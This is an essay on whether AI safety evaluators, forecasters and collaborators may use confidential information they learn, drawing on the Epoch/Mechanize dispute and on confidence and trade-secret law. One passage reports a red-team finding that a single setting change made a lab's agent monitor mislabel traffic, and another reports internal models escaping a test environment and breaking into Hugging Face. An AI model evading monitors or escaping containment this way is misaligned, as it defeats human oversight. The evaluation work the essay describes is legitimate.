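# Confidentiality and limits on the use of information in AI safety research collaborations

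## What safety collaborators learn, and how the dispute over its use began

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Much of the information they need is private. Before a model comes out, only the company that trained it knows how well it performs, which training methods failed, and how closely staff watch the AI agents that now do part of the company's work. So companies give some outsiders access to this information. A safety collaboration is work in which people from different organisations share non-public information to assess or reduce risks from AI.

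A test result that helps an evaluator judge whether a model is dangerous can also guide a competitor or tip off an investor. Safety work relies on much the same knowledge as "capabilities work", the field's term for work that makes AI systems more able rather than safer. The familiar worry is that collaborators will disclose what they learn. The dispute that broke out in public in April 2025 is instead about collaborators using that knowledge in a new job, a bet or a company of their own, even if they disclose nothing.

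### What each kind of collaboration reveals

The most common arrangement is pre-release evaluation, in which a company gives outside testers access to a model before the public gets it, usually through an interface that lets them send the model tasks over the internet and read its answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluation of leading models has taken this form. Testers sometimes get access to more than the future product, such as a version without the usual safeguards or the strongest model the company runs internally. They learn the model's scores and the kinds of task it still fails, but little about how the company built it. They also learn that a model of that strength exists, which may be the most valuable fact to a competitor. More people will soon be in this position, because the European Union's code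 of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to bring in independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

An embedded assessment goes much further, because outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single software setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to a person without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.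 The finding shows the value of embedded work but also its drawback, since the METR employee had to learn how the infrastructure worked to find the flaw.

The second assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Staff of METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigators had employee-like access, but they could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Since then, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised a standing arrangement, so this kind of access may become routine.

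Charnock and colleagues divide what such visitors learn into explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge includes the company's research strategy, its process for developing models and the ways its staff use AI internally. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot easily write down; the paper's examples are how engineers approach security problems and how they get better performance out of an agent. Visitors learn some things by accident. An evaluator in the building may overhear a conversation or notice a system unrelated to the assignment, and employees may tell a visitor informally what they would never put in a document, including worries they have not raised with their managers. The company has far less control over these encounters than over which files it shows.

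Outside scientists who work with company staff on a safety problem for months also see the failed attempts that published papers usually leave out. Knowing about these failures is worth money because a laboratory does not have to buy computing time to test methods it can already rule out.

Forecasters, who estimate how fast AI will improve and with what effects, want to know how much computing power a company plans to buy and what its researchers expect of the next model. They can learn a lot from public data, but they do better when people inside the industry speak to them openly. These conversations overlap with the last kind of collaboration, informal talk. Researchers from different organisations meet at conferences and in shared offices, and they trade impressions about which approaches look promising and which have quietly been abandoned. They sign no agreements and often don't say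 what the information is for, and a year later they may not remember where an idea came from.

### Keeping a secret and still misusing it

Someone who receives this kind of information may have a duty of non-disclosure, which means not passing it on to others, and a duty of non-use, which means not acting on it outside the purpose for which it was given. Acting on it for another purpose breaches the duty of non-use even if nobody else ever learns the information.

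Suppose a company lets an outside tester try an unreleased model, on the understanding that he will use what he sees only to write a safety report. He notices that the model drafts legal contracts far better than anything on the market. That evening he sells his shares in a firm that makes contract-drafting software. He never tells anyone what he saw, so he has kept his duty of non-disclosure, but he has broken his duty of non-use by trading on it.

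Limits on use can also apply to information that isn't confidential. Outside evaluations are partly meant to be published, and Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to issue detailed public reports at least once a quarter, with only narrow redactions. An evaluator under those terms may disclose a great deal, but still shouldn't use the same findings to help a competitor. A company could therefore reasonably ask evaluators to use information only for the purpose it was shared for, which a duty of secrecy alone doesn't cover.

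That question is easy to answer when a contract states a purpose, and harder in less formal settings. The tester with the shares knew the terms, but a forecaster who hears over dinner that a laboratory has given up on a technique has agreed to nothing. If she later avoids that technique in her own work, she may not notice that she is using what she heard, and an investigator would have no message to find or recipient to question.

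### Epoch and Mechanize

The episode that started the public argument falls towards the looser end of that range. It involved Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on AI progress, builds tests of what models can do and forecasts what will follow. On 17 April 2025, three people from Epoch announced a company called Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by workers' total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide, and said they wanted to realise their vision as soon as possible. Their backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe.

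Dyos (2025) reports in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch by the time of the announcement, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded it in 2022, planned to stay for about another month. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, reacted by calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the launch all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capabilities work at the leading companies.

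Chris Leong made the objection that matters most for confidentiality. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, that people can speak freely to forecasters and evaluators only if those who join such groups do not use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way". Epoch's funding added to the complaint, and one commenter under Leong's post put its grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, at $9 million.

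No critic identified a contract term or pledge that the three founders or their new company had violated, or a confidential fact that Mechanize had used. Epoch published much of its research, so the founders could have drawn on public material and skills they had built up on the job. Private information may still have gone into the company, since outsiders would be unlikely to know, but the case is not an example of a proven breach. The critics felt that people in such a role owe something even when they have promised nothing, and the dispute is about whether that is right.

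The move from Epoch to Mechanize was a short one because of what Mechanize sells, which is training environments for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, each environment for a coding agent consists of a written instruction, working software and a grader, which is a program that decides whether the agent did the job. One engineer takes about a week to build a task and spends most of that time making the grader fair, consistent and hard for a model to cheat.

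An evaluator needs almost the same thing. A test of coding ability also consists of a task and a grader, and it is worthless if the model can fool the grader. A developer can run the task once to measure a model, or run it many thousands of times and adjust the model after each batch to train it. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes Mechanize's environments and grading systems as serving both testing and training. So a person who has spent three years learning to measure AI models well has also learned most of a trade that makes them stronger, without breaching any confidence.

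Mechanize soon narrowed its aim to automating software engineering. Leong later noted with dismay that the company was going straight for this goal, and Barnett defended the choice in reply. In its profile on the job site Built In, *Mechanize Inc*, the company says it sells RL environments to the leading AI labs. According to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), Anthropic was reportedly one of its customers, and Mechanize offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. In 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million.

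In August 2026 Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, The Next Web reported. Google had completed the hiring by 12 September, according to Benzinga's *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize AI Talent Deal* (2026). According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly followed him. Mechanize has lost its founding team but expects to continue its remaining business, now run by Guive Assadi.

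Within about 17 months, a co-founder of a nonprofit that measured AI progress had moved to a supplier of training material and then to one of the companies whose progress he used to measure. Critics of the original launch may feel vindicated. The move is not new evidence about whether he misused anything, but it does show how much the industry will pay for skills like his.

### An evaluator at Lab A

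Real cases like this one are hard to argue from, because so much about them is unknown. A made-up case allows a cleaner comparison. An evaluator from an independent testing group spends some weeks inside a company, Lab A, to assess a model before its release. She comes away with three pieces of knowledge:

- (a) the score of the unreleased model on a demanding test, well above that of any public model;
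- (b) the fact that a costly training method, which Lab A tried for months, failed;
- (c) a much better grasp of how to build hard test tasks, some of it from Lab A's engineers and some from her own practice.

The score is a single fact that is easy to state, and it loses its value once Lab A publishes it. The failed method is just as easy to state, but it may stay useful for years, and she would use it mostly by avoiding that method. Her skill at building tasks is tacit knowledge, so she could not give it back or say confidently which parts of it came from Lab A.

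When the assignment ends, she considers three next steps. She could join a rival, Lab B. Such moves are ordinary, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) includes Nobel laureate John Jumper's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. She could bet on the model's release date on a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Or she could found a company that sells training tasks, which have buyers well beyond Mechanize's customers. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that Fleet, a two-year-old startup in the same business, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $750 million, more than seven times its previous one.

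In each cell below she tells nobody anything.

| What she knows | If she joins Lab B | If she bets on the release date | If she sells training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The unreleased score | She knows how far ahead Lab A is and sets her team's goals to match | She has good reason to think that a release is near | She knows which tasks the best models can already do, and skips them |
| (b) The failed method | She never proposes it, and Lab B saves the cost | It helps little, unless the failure has delayed the model | It helps if her customers' plans depend on that method |
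| (c) Skill at building hard tasks | Lab B's tests and training improve | It does not help | It is most of what she has to sell |

People who have thought about cases like hers hold roughly five views of what she may do.

- She has a professional duty not to use what she learned against the purpose for which Lab A let her in, much as a lawyer may not exploit what a client confides. This is Leong's side of the argument.
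- Trade-secret rules draw the right line. They would protect identifiable secrets, such as the score and the failed method, and leave her general skill and knowledge free: the experience a worker gains in a job and may lawfully take to the next one.
- The model to follow is the law on insider trading, which bans particular ways of profiting from information that investors would care about and do not yet have. The bet is then the main problem, and her choice of employer is mostly her own affair.
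- It depends on what she signed. Lab A and her employer should negotiate the terms before she enters the building, including any cooling-off period, a fixed time during which she may not take certain jobs.
- She may use what she knows as she thinks best, so long as she breaks no specific promise. Broad limits on use would do more harm than good.

Some of the disagreement between these views is about values, such as how bad it is to speed up AI, but much of it is about three questions of fact. The first is whether people can set aside what they know. If the evaluator cannot help steering Lab B away from the failed method, she cannot follow a rule that requires her to forget it, and only a limit on where she works would protect Lab A. The second is whether anyone can catch misuse. In most of the cells above she leaves no trace, and a rule that nobody can enforce may constrain only scrupulous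 people. The third is whether limits on use lead people to share more. Leong's argument assumes they do, but if Lab A would have shared just as much without them, the evaluator gives up her freedom for very little benefit.

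## The case for a professional duty not to use what is learned

Forecasters and evaluators get some of their best information from people who did not have to tell them anything. Suppose a researcher at an AI company explains to a forecaster why a costly project failed. She gains little and takes a risk, because she cannot know where the forecaster will be working in two years. She can judge that risk only by how forecasters usually behave.

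Leong argues that forecasters who leave to found a company that speeds up AI keep whatever they earn, while the loss of trust affects every forecaster who later asks for a frank conversation. Leong called the launch of Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons" because a few people had used up trust that many others depend on.

His first remedy was to choose staff more carefully, but he accepted that this has a drawback. Forecasting groups need some people who doubt that AI is dangerous, since a group made up only of worried people will tend to find the dangers it expects. But the doubters are also the most likely to see nothing wrong with using what they learn to build AI faster. A duty of non-use would ease this problem, because the group could hire doubters and still promise its sources that what they say will be used only for the forecast. In February 2026 Leong called for a rival to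 Epoch that people could trust with insights useful for capabilities work. He wrote that its staff would not need to share one view of AI, as long as they had a proper sense of responsibility.

Derek Shiller, replying to Leong's original post, added that optimists about AI can easily find ways to make money that depend on their staying optimistic. Shiller thought this bad for everyone's judgement, even when the optimists are honest. A forecaster who may start an AI company next year has a reason to conclude this year that such companies do good. A duty not to use what is learned would remove some of that temptation, though the forecaster could still sell his skills.

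The claim about a commons rests on a weak assumption, that people who lose faith in one group of forecasters also lose faith in the others. When Leong asked for a rival to Epoch, a member of Epoch's staff answered that at least seven groups, including METR, already did overlapping work and that more would be welcome. If a disappointed source can confide in one of those groups instead, what three of Epoch's former staff did harms Epoch but does little harm to other forecasters. Leong's argument is stronger for informal conversation, where people rarely know much about the listener beyond the kind of work he does.

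It is also unclear how much of the complaint is about information. In the discussion of his post, Leong compared talking to forecasters with talking to a doctor, lawyer or psychologist, but conceded that the analogy isn't perfect and that copying those professions' norms would probably be a mistake. When another commenter asked what the Mechanize founders had misused, he answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI. That objection would be just as strong if the founders had never had a private conversation. A rule about information can therefore address only part of the complaint, and existing duties give a good idea of how much.

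### The English duty of confidence

English judges have long enforced a duty not to misuse confidential information, even between people who belong to no profession and have signed nothing. The usual starting point is the test Megarry (1969) set out in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, a dispute about mopeds.

Coco had been designing a moped since 1965. In April 1967 he began talks with the Clark company about making it, and over three months he gave the company his drawings, a list of possible suppliers and other help. The two sides exchanged draft terms but never agreed. In July the company broke off the talks, saying that the drive mechanism would wear out the rear tyre, and announced that it would build a moped of its own. That moped, the Scamp, had a piston of Coco's design. Coco complained that Clark had used for itself what he had shared for a joint venture, not that it had told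 anyone his secrets.

Megarry held that someone who sues without a contract must normally show three things:

1. The information was confidential in nature.
2. The recipient got it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

Information that is already common knowledge cannot be confidential, but Megarry's test is otherwise fairly easy to meet. Something built entirely from public materials can be confidential if combining them took skill and ingenuity, and a very simple idea may be too. The unreleased score in the evaluator example would easily qualify, and so would the news that a training method had failed.

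The circumstances create an obligation if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. Megarry thought a recipient would have a hard time denying the obligation when people share commercially valuable information in a business-like way and for a common purpose. He excluded information "blurted out in public", and he doubted that courts should protect trivial gossip. An outside tester who received early access for a safety assessment would therefore probably owe the duty in England even without the paperwork. The forecaster at dinner is a harder case, because a laboratory's decision to abandon a technique is hardly trivial, but the person who mentions it may not expect the listener to keep it secret.

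Megarry included detriment in the test but left open whether the law always requires it. This matters for safety work because a person can profit from a company's secret without harming the company.

Megarry then applied the test and readily found that the talks were confidential. He thought that if a bystander had suggested a written promise of secrecy, both sides would have said that the duty was already obvious. But Coco's evidence left him unsure how much of the engine was confidential and how much was common in the trade. Clark was making about 200 Scamps a week and would have had to lay off 35 or 40 people if it stopped, so Megarry refused to halt production before a full trial. The company instead promised to pay five shillings per engine into a joint account.

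Megarry was unusually frank in the judgment about how hard the duty is to perform. Earlier judges had held, most recently in *Seager v Copydex*, that a recipient may not use a confidence as a "spring-board", even after the information has become public, because he would still have a head start. Megarry imagined someone who learns in confidence that a component will work if he makes it from aluminium instead of steel. He might have found this out alone in a week or in a year. To comply, he could hire someone to rediscover the idea without any hint from him, which Megarry thought absurdly artificial, or he could leave the field until the information became public, which seemed hardly more reasonable.

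Megarry tentatively suggested that in business the duty is probably a duty not to use the information without paying for it. This suits an inventor like Coco, who wanted a royalty, but it wouldn't help a source who spoke to a forecaster because she was worried about AI. Even if Lab B paid Lab A a fair price for the evaluator's knowledge, using it would still speed up capabilities work.

The test has lasted much better than that tentative answer. According to *Information Matters*, a guide by the London law firm Farrer & Co, the House of Lords and the UK Supreme Court have endorsed it, and courts in Australia and Canada have adopted it. The guide describes a later case in which a court barred the food company Bakkavor from using details of a rival's recipes. The ban lasted about nine months, the time Bakkavor had saved by using them. A temporary ban is easier to live with than Megarry's indefinite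 exile. Employers who sue former employees still claim breach of confidence alongside breach of contract, as in the High Court case *EMJ Plastics Limited v Mekina Industries Limited* (2026).

### Lac Minerals and the gold next door

The Canadian case of Lac Minerals went to judgment, and its facts can be understood without technical knowledge. Shannon (1990) sets out the dates in *Lac Minerals Ltd. v. International Corona Resources Ltd*. Corona was a small company with mining claims at Hemlo in northern Ontario. Its drilling suggested that the gold extended west under a neighbouring property. Corona published some of its results to attract investors and tried to buy that property.

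Lac, a much larger company, read about the results in a newsletter and asked to visit. On 6 May 1981 its geologists saw Corona's rock samples, test results and maps, and learned that Corona wanted the land next door. The companies discussed a joint venture two days later. On 30 June Corona gave Lac a full presentation of its findings, and Lac promised to send a proposal within three weeks. On 3 July Lac approached the owner of the neighbouring land and made its own offer, which the owner accepted later that month. No one had raised the confidentiality of the findings.

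The mine Lac built there became the largest gold mine in Canada. According to LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, Lac spent about $204 million on it, and the property was worth an estimated $700 million at the beginning of 1986.

Corona sued and won in every court. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *International Corona Resources Ltd. v. LAC Minerals Ltd* (1989), all five judges found a breach of confidence, applying a test very close to Megarry's. Three ordered Lac to hand over the mine in return for what it had spent on improvements, while the other two would have let Lac keep the mine and pay damages. Lac was liable even though Corona had published results, because Lac had learned much more from the private briefings. Shannon quotes the court's view that Lac was "uniquely disabled from pursuing property in the area for a period of time". Twenty years earlier, Megarry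 had thought it scarcely reasonable to shut one person out of a field that stays open to everyone else, but the Canadian judges did so for one area and a limited time.

The judges' disagreement is as useful to safety researchers as the result. Justice La Forest gave weight to a custom among mining companies. The Northern Miner's *A DECISION AT LAST*, in which the Toronto lawyer Karl Harries explained the ruling to the industry, describes the custom as not buying land that the other side in a serious negotiation is pursuing. La Forest saw no reason to "clutter normal business practice" with a contract where people already relied on such an understanding. Justice Sopinka replied that Corona could have asked Lac to promise not to buy the land alone, but hadn't. He admired the custom but would not turn it into a legal duty of loyalty, and the majority agreed with him on that point.

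Leong wants AI forecasters to have a custom like the geologists'. La Forest could rely on the geologists' custom because expert witnesses described it at the trial and people in the business already followed it. Forecasters had no settled custom in April 2025, when even people in Epoch's own circle disagreed about whether Mechanize's founders had done anything wrong. Harries warned that once written agreements become usual in an industry, a court may hold a company's failure to ask for one against it. As more AI companies put access terms in writing, the unwritten duty may therefore cover fewer cases.

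American researchers cannot count on the Canadian result. Shannon looked at how Kentucky judges would treat the same facts and found that they had mostly based the duty of confidence on an agreement between the parties, although some had held that partners owe each other good faith from their first negotiations.

### Professional and official codes

Lawyers have the most developed rules. In the United States each state sets its own, usually by adopting model rules from the American Bar Association. Rule 1.8(b), in the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, bars a lawyer from using information about a client's case "to the disadvantage of the client" without informed consent. The official comment, in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, gives an example that closely resembles Lac Minerals. A lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy several parcels of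 land may not buy one of them to compete with the client, or advise another client to do so. But a lawyer who learns in one case how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge for other clients, because doing so does not harm the first client.

Rule 1.9(c) continues the ban after the case ends, except for information that has become "generally known", according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion makes confidentiality exception for 'generally known' info*. The association later explained the term in a formal opinion. A fact widely recognised in the client's industry may qualify, but a fact does not qualify merely because it was discussed in open court or is available in a public library, according to the ABA Journal's *Can news on social media be 'generally known'?*. The Minnesota State Bar Association (2018) criticised the opinion for not addressing the "stock-in-trade"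 exception, which broadly lets lawyers use the general know-how they gain in practice.

Rule 1.9 restricts the lawyer's next job as well as her use of information. Without the former client's written consent, she may not switch to the opposing side in the same matter or one closely related to it. English law can reach a similar result, as it did when Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a former client of the accountants KPMG, sued the firm. Professional duties can therefore limit whom a person may work for, but only in connection with a particular dispute.

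The law of agency covers anyone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, such as an employee or an estate agent. Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, forbids an agent to "use or communicate confidential information of the principal for the agent's own purposes" or for a third party's. An agent who profits privately from the information breaks this rule even if the principal isn't harmed, whereas the lawyers' rule depends on harm to the client. The agent may use the information if the principal consents, provided she acts in good faith and reveals the facts that matter. The Restatement also allows an agent to prepare to compete while still in the job, and to start competing once it ends.

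Under a regulation written with financial gain in mind, US federal employees may not "engage in a financial transaction using nonpublic information" or allow its improper use to further a private interest (reproduced in LegalFix's *Use of nonpublic information*). The rule covers anything they learn through the job and should realise the public doesn't have. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, places the rule under the principle that public service is a public trust. A federal employee who tests an unreleased AI model already has this duty, whatever her agency has agreed with the company.

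Accountants' codes differ on whether they restrict the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure. The American Institute of CPAs words its rule on client information as a ban on disclosure without the client's consent. The international code of ethics for accountants, set by the standard-setting board IESBA, also forbids using confidential information for the advantage of the accountant or a third party. It lets accountants who change jobs draw on their prior experience, a distinction similar to the one between a secret and general skill and knowledge.

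Journal referees may be the best model for AI evaluators. Scientists who review a paper before publication often compete with its authors, which is why they are qualified to judge it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, tells reviewers not to use what they learn to benefit themselves or anyone else. Reviewers don't need a licence and usually aren't paid. If one breaks the rule, an editor can stop sending her papers and perhaps complain to her university. Scientists accept the duty anyway because other scientists will review their own unpublished work. AI evaluators lack that incentive, since the labs they evaluate will never review them, but the example shows that a field can agree on such a rule without a powerful regulator.

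### Where safety work fits, and where it doesn't

These duties work best when the person bound by them can tell whose information she holds and what it is for, accepted the limits when she joined, and answers to a body that can discipline her. Safety collaborations meet these conditions unevenly.

| Kind of collaboration | Whose information | Purpose | Consent on entry | Who can punish misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
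| Pre-release evaluation | The company's | A set assessment | Usually, through access terms | Her employer; the company can refuse further access |
| Embedded assessment | The company's | A set assessment, though she sees much besides | Yes | The same |
| Long research project with company staff | The company's and the research team's | Clear at first, looser as the project grows | Often | Her university or employer |
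| Forecasting | Many sources', often mixed together | To understand AI progress, which covers nearly everything | Rarely | Her employer, while she stays |
| Informal talk | Often unclear | Usually unstated | No | Nobody, apart from people who stop talking to her |

A professional duty therefore works well for evaluation but poorly for informal conversation. Leong's argument, however, is mostly about forecasting and conversation, where the conditions for such a duty are weakest.

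A group could fix some of this by having every new forecaster promise to use private information only for the group's research, and by telling sources about the promise before they speak. Candidates who wanted to keep the option of founding an AI company on what they learned could say so, and the group could decide whether to hire them. Such a promise would be fair to the people who made it, and it would not apply retroactively to Mechanize's founders, who are not known to have made one while at Epoch.

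A duty not to use what is learned is harder to enforce against AI evaluators than against lawyers. A lawyer keeps her licence when she changes jobs, so the body that granted it can still punish her years later for misusing a former client's secrets. AI evaluators don't need a licence. An employer can dismiss an evaluator who misuses information, but not after she resigns, when she is most likely to be tempted. If the lab whose information she misused then refuses to work with her old group, the colleagues who stayed suffer for what she did.

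### To whom the duty would be owed

An evaluator could most obviously owe this duty to the company that supplied the information, and that version of the duty would be the easiest to state. It would have to be defined by purpose, so that she may use what she learns for the assessment, including a critical one, and for nothing else. She can't owe the company the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, because her job may be to publish findings that damage it. A ban on using information to the company's disadvantage would, taken literally, forbid a damning safety report. The law of agency doesn't fit her role either, since an independent evaluator should not be under the company's control.

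A duty to the company also has a gap that matters a great deal to Leong. In all these systems, the person who is owed the duty can waive it. Lab A could hire the evaluator the week after her assessment to work on its next model, and consent to her using everything she saw. She would then be using what she learned to advance capabilities without breaching any confidence.

A researcher probably does not owe this duty to her funder. The secrets do not belong to the funder, and a donor who could decide what researchers did with their knowledge years later would have a great deal of power over a small field. Funders do have an interest in what researchers do later. Epoch's donors gave money to make AI go well, and Leong suggested that the launch of Mechanize made Epoch's work look like a worse use of it. But a funder can respond by attaching conditions to its next grant, or by not making one.

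The colleagues and sources who speak freely best fit Leong's idea of a commons, but they are too many and too loosely connected to act as a client. None of them could release her from the duty, and she would have nobody to ask whether a new job was acceptable.

The remaining candidate is the public, for whose sake people do safety work. But the two sides disagree about what is in the public's interest. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, told Leong that speeding up AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, without predictable long-term harms large enough to outweigh them. A duty to the public not to accelerate AI would assume that he is wrong. Nobody who agreed with him could sincerely accept it, so forecasting groups would be back to hiring only people who share one view.

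The most workable version is a narrow duty, owed to whoever supplied the information, to use it only for the purpose for which they gave it. Barnett and Leong could both accept this. It would protect the candour Leong cares about, as far as a promise can, and leave the question of how fast AI should advance for a separate debate.

### What the evaluator could still do

Suppose the evaluator from Lab A had accepted this narrow duty before her visit. Betting on the model's release date would clearly breach it, because she learned of the strong score to judge whether the model was safe and would be using it to make money. Her bet might not disadvantage Lab A, so a rule like the lawyers', which depends on disadvantage to the client, could allow it. The federal employees' rule targets this sort of conduct, and a rule about purpose also prohibits it.

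A researcher who knows Lab A's unreleased score could still take a job at Lab B, because the duty covers what she knows, not whom she works for. She could not use the score to set her new team's targets. Once Lab A published it, she could use it like anyone else, but if the springboard cases are a guide, she still could not use plans she had based on it before publication.

Knowing about the failed training method would put her in the position of Megarry's man with the aluminium component. If a colleague at Lab B proposed the method, she could not warn him against it, and she could hardly argue for it in good faith. She might ask to stay out of the decision, but her colleagues would know where she had been, and if she withdrew whenever that method came up, they could probably guess why. So although her duty is clear in this case, she may be unable to fulfil it completely.

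She could mostly keep using her skill at building hard tasks. Lawyers keep their general professional knowledge and accountants their prior experience, and nothing in their codes suggests that an evaluator should have to give up her skill. She could therefore found the company that sells training tasks, as long as she didn't use any particular technique that Lab A's engineers had shown her or rely on the unreleased score to decide which tasks to skip. Leong would probably dislike that company as much as he disliked Mechanize, but a duty modelled on the professions would not stop her from founding it.

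## The case for protecting named secrets and leaving skill free

Trade-secret law focuses on the information rather than the role of the person who holds it. A company that sues must identify specific information and show that it was secret and valuable, and that the defendant wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it. A person remains free to use anything she learned that the company cannot identify. Supporters can defend this line without settling what an evaluator owes to her sources or to the public, and a researcher can work out roughly what she may use before she accepts a new job.

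These rules already bind safety researchers, whether or not the field adopts them as its ethical standard, and companies are suing under them more often. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, reports 1,552 new federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024.

### What the American statute requires

Stealing a trade secret has been a federal crime in the United States since 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the thief must know that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue in federal court (18 U.S.C. §1836). The definitions that decide most cases are in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021).

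Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. "Other people" originally meant the public, but in 2016 Congress changed this to people who could profit from the information. So if staff at every leading laboratory already know that a training method fails, the failure is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

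The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, usually shown by access controls and confidentiality agreements. A company can share a secret with outsiders without losing protection, provided they have a duty to guard it. If Lab A gave evaluators access without any confidentiality terms, anyone it later sued would argue that it had not taken reasonable measures, so companies have a good reason to insist on written agreements even with people they trust.

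The last element is misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret if she acquires it when she knows, or has reason to know, that it came through improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. She also misappropriates it if she discloses or uses it without consent when she knew or should have known that she got it under a duty to keep it secret or "limit the use" of it. An evaluator who lawfully learned a secret under terms that confined it to a safety assessment therefore has a duty under the Act not to use it for anything else.

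It is always lawful to work out a secret without access to it (independent derivation) or to take a product apart to learn how it works (reverse engineering). If Lab B spends its own money to discover that Lab A's abandoned method fails, it owes Lab A nothing.

The definition also covers secrets learned by accident, which matters for embedded evaluators who overhear things. An evaluator who learns a trade secret by mistake may not use or disclose it without consent if she realises this before she has materially changed her position in reliance on it.

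Trade-secret law guards companies against the frank conversations that Leong wanted to protect, and does very little for the people who take the risk of talking. A researcher who explains to a forecaster why a project failed probably owes her employer a duty of secrecy. If the failure is a trade secret, and the forecaster has reason to know that she should not have told him, he misappropriates it by using it, and the Act has no exception for forecasts. Her employer could sue them both. She could not sue him for exploiting her trust, because the secret was never hers.

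A company that wins can recover its losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. It can also order the defendant to stop. The Act gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence, but has no general exception for disclosures that serve the public interest.

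### Europe and England

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in nearly the same way. Article 4 makes it unlawful to acquire one through unauthorised access, copying, or other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. It also makes it unlawful to use or disclose one in breach of a confidentiality agreement or a duty to limit its use. Someone who gets a secret from another person is liable if he knew, or ought to have known, that the other person was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

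The directive differs most in how openly it protects workers. Under Article 1(3), it offers no ground for restricting employees' mobility. It cannot limit their use of information that is not a trade secret, or of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of their employment. The American definitions contain no such passage, so American judges have had to protect skill themselves. However, Article 1(3) mentions only employees, and an outside evaluator who spends three weeks at a company is not one. To keep using what she learned, she would have to rely on the definition of a trade secret or on the fact that she was exercising skills from her own job.

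English judges had reached a similar position before the directive. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and set up a rival business with several of its staff. They knew the customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal held that once a job ends, the implied duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity, and that the sales information did not qualify. The judges also considered whether the employee could easily separate the disputed information from other information he was free to use. This factor favours people with tacit knowledge, who can't separate what they learned at one company from their general skill.

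### Knowledge that stays in the head

American law generally still protects a trade secret when someone carries it out in her memory. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information "whether tangible or intangible", and "whether or how stored". In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), a pension analyst left his firm without taking any documents and used his memory to win 15 of its clients. The Supreme Court of Ohio held, under that state's similar statute, that a client list that is a trade secret remains one when somebody has memorised it. Otherwise, people could avoid liability by memorising a secret instead of copying it.

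The main California authority on general skill and knowledge is *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020). Hooked, a start-up, sued Apple after it hired some of Hooked's staff, claiming that they had brought its secrets with them. According to Mondaq, the court rejected the idea that an employee misappropriates a secret by using his own knowledge for a new employer. It held that allowing such a claim would be "equivalent to retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete", meaning a promise not to work for rivals. California has long refused to enforce such promises, and since January 2024 employers there have had to notify staff that any they signed are void.

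A file of training settings is clearly a secret, and knowing how to debug a training run is clearly a skill. Much of what AI researchers know lies between the two, such as a sense that a certain family of methods becomes unstable in large models. A researcher may have learned this from one company's expensive experiments, but she remembers it as judgement. The more general the lesson, the harder it is for the company to show ownership.

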